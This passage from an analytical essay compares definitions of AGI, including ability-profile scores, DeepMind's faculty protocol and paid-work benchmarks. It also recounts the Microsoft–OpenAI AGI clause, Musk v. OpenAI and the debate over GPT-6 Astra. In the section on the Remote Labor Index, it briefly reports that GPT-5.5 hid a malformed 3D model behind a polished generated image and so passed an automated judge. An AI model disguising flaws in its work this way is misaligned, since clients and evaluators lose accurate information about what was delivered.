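| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Decide which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
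| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each entry is a sum of smaller scores. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning consist of 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for working out what other people know, 1 out of 1 for planning and 0 out of 1 for adaptation. In a typical test of adaptation, people sort cards by a hidden rule when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong".

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of those points, and processing images and sound, for which GPT-4 scored zero, accounts for another 10. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. Both models scored zero for storage, meaning that neither could reliably keep new information from one session to the next, such as a person's name, a shopping list or a new format for a balance sheet. Researchers call such an uneven pattern, with some abilities far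 above human level and others far below it, a jagged profile.

Hendrycks and colleagues still list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. At least one of the GPT-5 scores, the one for adaptation, is almost certainly too low for newer models. That test requires much the same skill as the ARC-AGI-3 games, at which the best models of 2026 outperform most people.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took the result to mean that AI was already halfway to AGI and that ordinary research and engineering would cover most of the rest. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. "Halfway" is misleading because some points are harder to earn than others. GPT-4 already had the points for fast reading and simple arithmetic, while the ten for memory storage may require a different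 design.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 44%, because it earned 57 of the 90 points available outside storage (57/90 × 70). If speed did not count, it would have 54 points out of 90, or 60%. GPT-5 would score at least as high as GPT-4 under any weights, because it did at least as well on every ability. But the weights affect how close a model seems to AGI, which is what most people want to know from such a score.

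A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which goes well beyond having a degree. A graduate who has forgotten calculus and cannot keep a beat would score below 100%. Anyone can grade a model from the published task descriptions, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder for companies to train against than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may reach different totals.

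### Whether strengths can make up for a zero

A model could score 90% on this definition while storing no memories at all. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the total itself, because a simple average lets great skill at mathematics offset a complete lack of memory. He replaces it with a family of averages:

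AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

- s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, each from 0 to 100.
- p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the simple average.
- At p = 0, where the formula as written does not work, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root.
- At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

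For a system with only two scores, 90 and 10, the simple average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. If the scores are 100 and 0, the simple average is still 50, but the other two are zero. Fourati's final measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. He worked from an earlier total for GPT-5, which was 58% instead of 57%:

| Model | Simple average | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
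|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

A score of zero should make a geometric mean zero. GPT-5's is 16 because the formula breaks down when a score is exactly zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the 16. The 24 is more reliable, since a true zero would lower it only to about 22. Nearly all of it comes from values of p above 0, where strengths still partly offset weaknesses.

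A system's score can depend heavily on which average is used. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get 90% on the simple average but less than 40% on Fourati's measure.

Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with other tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because those puzzles test only a small part of what the ten abilities cover. A competition entry has since solved more than 90% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which does not mean it is 90% of the way to AGI.

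Memory provides a stronger argument for penalizing a zero heavily, because a worker who forgets everything overnight cannot learn a job, however good at mathematics they are. Under Fourati's measure, however, a deaf person who scored zero for auditory processing would also lose most of their score, although deafness does not make anyone less intelligent. The formula treats all ten abilities alike, but how much a zero should matter depends on which ability is missing.

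The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. When Fourati applies geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's score for hearing drops from 60 to almost zero because it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and telling the sounds of words apart, despite a perfect score for transcribing speech. The same method would give a person with no sense of rhythm a hearing score near zero.

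Fourati also simulates a future model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30 on memory storage. The simple average rises by only 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. Such a large increase is reasonable if memory is what holds the system back. But it also shows that the measure is extremely sensitive to the difference between no memory and a little, and whether a model has any depends partly on what counts as memory.

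### Notes, search engines and other aids

Developers can work around a model's lack of memory by giving it a very long context, meaning the text it can take into account at once, and reloading the relevant history each time. They can also connect it to a search engine to look up facts it might otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and they say it fails for tasks that build up weeks of information. They would accept an added module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience.

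Their tests, however, mostly measure results. One requires the model to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. An agent that saved the address in a file and later read it would pass, as would a person with a notebook. Ruling this out would bring back a condition about how the system works. It seems better to make the test harder by checking whether an agent with its notes improves at a job over several months. If it does, where the memory is stored matters little for a definition based on ability.

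*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at DeepMind, takes roughly this position. It proposes testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and because people use the system as a whole. The researchers acknowledge that this has odd consequences. The score then depends on the software around the model, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of memory for historical events also becomes a test of searching if the system can go online. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison have the same tools. Morris and colleagues had also considered comparing AI with people who use tools. They suggested that a driver with modern safety aids may be the useful comparison for judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough.

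### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, divide intelligence into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, such as recognising when it is probably wrong. Executive functions include planning and resisting an impulse. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

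The test protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of private tasks that it cannot have seen in training, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. This produces ten separate scores and no total, which avoids the dispute about how to weight the faculties.

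Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. This is a demanding standard. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be larger, but most of the sample would still fail.

The reference class matters even more for specialised skills. A system that produced a mediocre translation of a contract from Polish into Korean would outperform nearly everyone in DeepMind's sample and most well-educated adults, because few of them could translate any of it. Morris and colleagues would compare the system only with people who know both languages, and against them it might not reach the 50th percentile. A stricter reference class therefore makes a model's specialist strengths look less impressive. But a system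 that cannot remember yesterday's conversation will fail against any of these groups, because almost everyone can do that.

Even with an agreed reference class, a test that works for people may measure something else in a machine. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of the bar exam. A good result is evidence that a student will make a competent lawyer, because the exam was designed for people. A student who passes has probably also learned to follow a client's story and notice when something is missing, but a model that passes may have learned neither. In a study described by Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac found a strong common factor in the benchmark scores of 591 language models, but concluded that the scores were evidence of achievement more than intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to catch memorised answers. This is sensible, but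 it does not show whether a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

Burnell and colleagues present only hypothetical profiles, with no scores for real systems, because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell and Kelly announced a contest to fill this gap, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

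*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the winners, describes simple games for testing executive functions. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five in-game days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then wrote that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building. In another set of games, based on Pokémon battles, some models kept rechecking what they had already found out. All five human testers found these games easy.

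The failures are informative, but five testers are far from the representative sample that DeepMind's protocol requires. zxsimon also notes that a low score may reflect poorly worded instructions, and that nobody has shown that success in these games carries over to real work.

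## Defining AGI by economic output, and the contract that depended on it

A definition of AGI based on paid work avoids the question of whether test scores carry over to real jobs, because it measures performance on the jobs themselves. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can apply this without a theory of intelligence, and employers judge the quality of work every day. But almost every phrase in the definition has several readings, which can give different answers about whether a given system is AGI.

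### The Charter's wording

OpenAI did not specify where "highly autonomous" begins. An assistant that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct is less autonomous than one that takes a client's instructions and delivers the finished document. On the six-level scale of Morris and colleagues, the threshold could be at level 4, where AI leads the work under human guidance, or only at level 5, where it acts on its own. Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever instead wrote "automated systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*, their 2019 explanation of the company's new legal structure. This is arguably a weaker condition, since a car wash is automated but has little autonomy.

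A system that only matches humans does not "outperform" them, but the definition doesn't specify which humans it must beat. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) notes that definitions like this one could refer to the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. For paid work, the natural comparison is with people who do the job for a living, since they are the people an employer would otherwise hire. Even then, beating a typical accountant is much easier than beating the best one. Cost also matters, because few employers would use a system that writes slightly better reports at ten times the price, even though it outperforms people in one sense.

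"Most" could refer to tasks, occupations, workers or wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses wages. Fletcher and Khan describe his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without realising it is not a person. Mann would count AI as transformative once agents could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

"Economically valuable work" includes nursing, building and cleaning, but seems to leave out looking after one's own children. Some people take it to mean only mental work, which excludes a large part of the economy. Fortune (2025), for example, restated OpenAI's definition in terms of "economically-valuable cognitive tasks". The measured value of work also changes with prices. If AI makes translation almost free, translators' wages will fall and translation will count for less in any total weighted by wages, so a system could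 lower its own score by translating well. Using the wages of a fixed year would solve this, but OpenAI did not name one.

As an example, imagine a town with 100 workers and an AI system that outperforms people in three of its five occupations:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Does the system outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20 | $40,000 | $0.80 million | Yes |
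| Software engineers | 15 | $120,000 | $1.80 million | Yes |
| Lawyers | 5 | $200,000 | $1.00 million | Yes |
| Care workers | 35 | $30,000 | $1.05 million | No |
| Builders | 25 | $50,000 | $1.25 million | No |

Workers in the three occupations make up 40% of the workforce but earn 61% of the wages ($3.6 million out of $5.9 million). The system is therefore AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to workers. If physical work does not count, the system outperforms all the remaining workers. If physical work does count, but a lawyer has to check everything the system drafts and this makes its legal work insufficiently autonomous, its share of wages drops to 44% and it is not AGI by wages either.

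### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's own test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and are the occupations with the largest total wages in each sector among those where at least 60% of the job is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task would take an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same profession compared unlabelled results from people and models. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

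SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 set a record on GDPval in April 2026. The aggregator *LLM Benchmark Watch* gives the score as 84.9%, although it gets the model's release date wrong. If that figure includes both wins and ties, as in the original paper, professionals preferred the human's work about 15% of the time.

Many recent results come from GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test that ranks models against one another with Elo ratings, as in chess. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, and *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives 1,861 for Claude Opus 5. These ratings do not show whether any model beats professionals, which OpenAI's definition requires.

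A newer model does not always do better, either. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs this version, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would lose about 56% of their contests. Astra took only 24 turns per task, against Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early. But on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI found that Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%.

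*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets models a harder test made up of whole freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and game development. Each of the 240 projects consists of a client's brief, the files needed and a professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

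The best rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it had reached 15.8% by July 2026, a slight correction to the 16.1% that Clark (2026) had reported in *Import AI 464*. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the best current models would probably score higher.

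The failures are often basic. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's online leaderboard, attributes 46% of the early failures to poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 36% to incomplete work, such as truncated videos. In a later bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and hid the flaws with an attractive picture from an image generator. An automated judge that does not open the 3D file will miss this. When the Center tried such a judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

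GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on GDPval and 6% on the freelance projects, mainly because the tests sample different work. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and presentations that professionals produce, while the freelance projects include a lot of design, video and audio work, which models do less well. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models do worse when given less background information, and in ordinary jobs people often have to find that information themselves.

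Both tests exclude physical labour and work that requires talking to clients or colleagues, so neither comes close to covering all paid work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of both tests for the research group Epoch AI, concludes that even high scores would not imply that AI can automate digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. That seems right, so a very high score would not prove that a system is "highly autonomous".

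In the freelance data, whether a system can do "most" of the work also depends on whether one counts projects, money or hours. A system that completed the cheaper half of the projects would have an automation rate of 50%. But none of those projects cost more than $200, so they account for at most about a sixth of the money. Counting hours would give a different answer again. The Center found that models are no less successful on projects that take people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly.

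### How wording moves forecasts

Small differences in wording can also change predictions by decades. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the forecast for full automation of labour did not reach 50% until 2116.

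The 2047 date came from a question about tasks, and the 2116 date from one about occupations. Both questions asked what machines would be able to do, not whether employers would use them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. No fact about AI can explain this gap, and a likely reason for it is that people reading "every task" think of separate problems for a machine to solve, while those reading "every occupation" think of a surgeon or a teacher, with all the judgement and responsibility the job involves.

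The previous year's survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Both dates then moved much closer, but in both surveys the choice of question affected the dates more than the year's progress did. All these answers predate the agents of 2026, so the gap between the answers to the two questions is now more informative than the dates themselves. Both questions are also stricter than OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to do most work, not all of it.

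### The AGI clause

In its 2018 term sheet, OpenAI told investors to think of an investment as a donation, because it might be hard to predict how money would matter once AGI existed. The term sheet is one of the documents in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI needed the money for computing but did not want to become a product company, so it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The licence would not cover AGI.

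The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI almost as the Charter does, but used the singular "a highly autonomous system". The contract therefore seems to require a single system that does most valuable work, whereas the Charter's "systems" might include a collection of specialist programs.

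OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, as Fortune (2024) explained. Some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Futurism summarised, but Microsoft was so far behind in AI that it agreed anyway.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the work-based definition. OpenAI did not then expect to make an annual profit until 2029, so the new condition seemed to put AGI many years away. But the condition referred to the ability to generate profits, and people can disagree about whether a system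 has that ability long before it has earned the money. Fletcher and Khan add that it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to "generate" a profit, as opposed to a company making one by selling the system.

By 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI were in open dispute. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking", as quoted in Slashdot's *What is AGI?*. OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would have been weak evidence of AGI under OpenAI's own definition, because programming is only one kind of valuable work.

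The companies settled the dispute in October. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire by 2030 in any case. OpenAI did not name the experts or explain their criteria in the announcement.

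On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and in September Brockman said that AGI no longer triggers a contract.

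### What each company stood to gain

Until April 2026, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to resist. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. If OpenAI earned $50 billion in a year, for example, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion, so declaring AGI a year earlier could have saved it that amount. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI after October 2025, but it would have recovered only a fraction of the lost payments through its shares. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a threshold like this may reward postponement and ambiguity, but in this case it did so only for Microsoft.

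Declaring AGI early was also risky for OpenAI because Microsoft could have sued, and a long court case against its largest backer would have been hard on a company that constantly needed capital. The clause was probably more useful as a threat. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which Fortune describes as a possible source of leverage. In the October settlement, Microsoft got rights to models developed after AGI, and OpenAI got Microsoft's support for turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

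Courts can interpret a vague contract term such as "reasonable care" by consulting a long line of earlier cases, but there were none for AGI. The 2019 contract also left the decision to a party with a large interest in the answer. The profit test replaced the vague term with a measurable one, but profit doesn't measure generality. One very profitable narrow product might have met the test, while a general system that OpenAI gave away would not. The expert panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to choose between counting workers and counting wages, or decide whether nursing counts. Only the April 2026 terms solved both problems, by relying on dates and a cap that anyone can check.

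The vagueness may have been useful at first, because it let OpenAI believe in 2019 that it had kept AGI out of commercial control and let Microsoft believe that the clause would never matter. A precise definition might have prevented the deal, or at least forced the companies to have their argument six years earlier.

### AGI in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission. Fletcher and Khan report that he claimed GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. If so, Microsoft's licence for pre-AGI technology did not cover them, and OpenAI had given Microsoft technology it had promised to keep.

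The lawsuit gave OpenAI the opposite incentive to the one it had in its negotiations with Microsoft. An early AGI would have freed the company from obligations to Microsoft, but it would also have helped the plaintiff in the lawsuit. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning autonomy or specifying that it must outperform them in most valuable work. Taken literally, this description would include Deep Blue, which outperformed humans at chess.

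The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The Charter and the 2019 contract were exhibits, and OpenAI's mission was central to Musk's claims, but the lawyers hardly discussed what AGI is. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers assured the jury that "this isn't a technical case". She said the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and she barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

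Musk wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). The nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The judge adopted the verdict on 18 May and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft.

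The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* stresses that the verdict was about timing and did not settle whether Musk's complaint was right. The court did not decide whether GPT-4 is AGI or how to interpret OpenAI's definition. Musk promised to appeal (PBS, 2026), but judges could decide an appeal about the filing deadline without considering either question.

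## Claims that AGI has arrived

By September 2026, OpenAI could call a model AGI without affecting its contract with Microsoft. It came close to doing so on 3 September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman told reporters at the end of the briefing, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition.

### The announcement and its evidence

Brockman spoke mostly for himself when he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, and Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company is not officially calling the model AGI. When asked whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration,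 Brockman instead called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he once predicted, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Describing AGI as an era makes the claim hard to refute, because an era has no defined threshold.

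At about the same time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes an earlier change in his view. In January 2025 he was eager to say that AGI was close, but by August he was saying that the term was not useful. Windows Central later reported that he had suggested AGI might already have "whooshed by". Altman may be right that the term is of little use, but if so, his company's announcement adds little to Astra's test results.

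Those results were strong. Besides its scores in mathematics and on the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra got 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Brockman most emphasized its use of ordinary computer programs. Companies have had to write special connections between AI models and each piece of software, although people, who have general intelligence, already use that software through its existing interface. An agent that can use the screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle do anything an office worker does at a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed more than a quarter of the test.

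TechRepublic pointed out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of how well models do paid work. The omission matters because GDPval is the company's closest match to the definition of AGI in its Charter. Astra also scored slightly below Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of the test.

The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score should also be interpreted with caution. In August, Nvidia reported 100% on the public games with an older model, Claude Opus 5, which scores only about 30% without the memory and tools that Nvidia added. If a top score were proof of AGI, Nvidia would have achieved AGI first, with a model that nobody had called AGI.

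### The case for arrival

The best arguments for arrival are older than Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay in 2023 saying that AGI already existed. Agüera y Arcas restated the case to Musser after the launch. It goes roughly like this:

1. Generality is separate from skill, so a system can be general and still do many things badly.
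2. Predicting the next word of any text takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.
3. A model that has learned to do this can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, including ones that nobody directly trained it to do.
4. Language models have therefore been general since they began to use language well.

The separation of generality from skill is sound, and the claim about world knowledge has held up in later models. Human brains might seem to be a counterexample, because in humans language is not the source of other abilities. People who lose the ability to use words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are built differently, with no clean separation between language and reasoning, and that they can use other programs where they are weak.

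The word "attempt" is a problem because a chatbot of 2023 would accept almost any request but often got the answer wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared such models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its obvious limits. The comparison is only partly fair, because a slow computer like ENIAC still gets the right answer, while a model that gives a wrong diagnosis has not done a doctor's job. The models of 2023 qualify as AGI if the term requires no particular level of skill, but most people who use it expect some minimum.

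Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, accepted such a minimum in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, as people have, but not perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mind or superhuman ability. No individual person would pass if all of these were required. They add that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, so refusing the same evidence from a machine would be arbitrary. They conclude that AGI is already here because current models converse like people and solve expert problems in many fields.

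This is a better argument, and it answers many casual denials. One weakness is that the same behaviour may be weaker evidence in a machine than in a person, as with the bar exam. Another is that "enough" has no fixed value. A model that forgets everything between sessions might still count as intelligent, as a person with severe amnesia does, but it could not hold down most jobs. Chen and colleagues have a strong case if AGI means a mind of a certain breadth, but a much weaker one if it means the ability to replace workers.

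### What critics say is missing

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis listed what he thought models still lacked: reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), long-term memory, consistency across tasks, and the ability to form their own scientific hypotheses. Some of this list is out of date.

Reasoning is the clearest example, given what the best models now do in mathematics. Planning has improved almost as much, at least in software, where agents finish day-long jobs. Yann LeCun has argued that language models lack the world models that planning needs. Yet when ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code during one ARC-AGI-3 maze game, it built something very similar to a world model. It wrote a program to navigate the maze, extended it to cover fights with guards and then moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the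 screen. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks cope poorly with situations unlike their training data, and results on unfamiliar games count against the strong form of that view too. Both critics can still point out that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, which a kitchen or a hospital ward does not.

The objection about memory has held up better. An agent can save notes and read them later, but no published test shows one getting steadily better at a job over several months, as a new employee does. Consistency also remains a problem. Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems but scored below 50% on AutomationBench's business workflows. That result is hard to interpret without a human score on the workflows, but few people would expect a research mathematician to find them harder than the FrontierMath problems.

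The remaining objection is about invention. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first claim is an odd reason to deny that Astra is AGI, since a system that did everything Goertzel can do would meet most definitions. The second is closer to the point made by Hassabis, who asked whether a system could invent Go or come up with relativity, rather than play the game or prove other people's conjectures. Astra helped to improve a known result about the gaps between prime numbers. That is original work, but mathematicians had already posed the question, so Hassabis's objection still applies. It is far too strict as a condition for human-level intelligence, though, because almost nobody has ever invented anything like relativity.

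Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, takes the opposite approach and looks for simple tasks that Astra fails. He told Information Age he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few such failures would disprove only the claim that Astra matches every human mental ability, and few definitions of AGI require that.

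### Verdicts under the main definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones sorted definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement, and added the position that no single threshold makes sense. He then applied them to a typical claim that AGI has arrived, using evidence about the systems of 2024 and 2025. The last column of this table does the same for Astra.

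| Family of definition | What counts | Systems of 2024–2025 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | AGI, if the tasks are favourable | AGI, over a much wider choice of tasks |
| Economic output | Outperforming people at most paid work | Undecided | Not shown |
| DeepMind's levels | Skill and breadth on a scale | Emerging AGI | At least Emerging, perhaps Competent |
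| Psychological profile | Matching a well-educated adult in every broad ability | Not AGI | Not shown, with memory the main doubt |
| Learning efficiency | Acquiring new skills as efficiently as people | Not AGI | Close, depending on the software around the model |
| No threshold | – | No verdict | No verdict |

**Economic output.** Recent models do well on GDPval but badly on whole freelance projects. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this, so Brockman's claim is unproven by that definition.

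**DeepMind's levels.** Astra probably matches the median skilled adult in mathematics, programming and much document work, but nobody has tested it on enough tasks to show that it reaches the Competent level overall. This matters because Competent, rather than Emerging, best fits what people had usually meant by AGI.

**Psychological profile.** Astra has no published score, so whether it qualifies as AGI under this definition depends mainly on how its memory is scored. A zero for storing memories would disqualify it however well it did elsewhere, but it might earn some points if saved notes count as stored memories.

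The verdict on learning efficiency has changed the most. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline when run with software that preserved its reasoning. It did much worse with the standard software, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that too.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgement, and it counts equally against saying that Astra is not AGI.

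Aguilera Briones also graded each family of definitions on five points: whether it yields a clear test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies whom to compare the system with, and stays stable over time. The performance family, which makes it easiest to claim that AGI has arrived, got a middling grade for clear tests and the lowest grade on the other four points. The psychological and learning families got the top grade for clear tests, breadth and the comparison group. He chose and graded the definitions himself, and nobody else has checked whether independent graders would agree, but the pattern is plausible.

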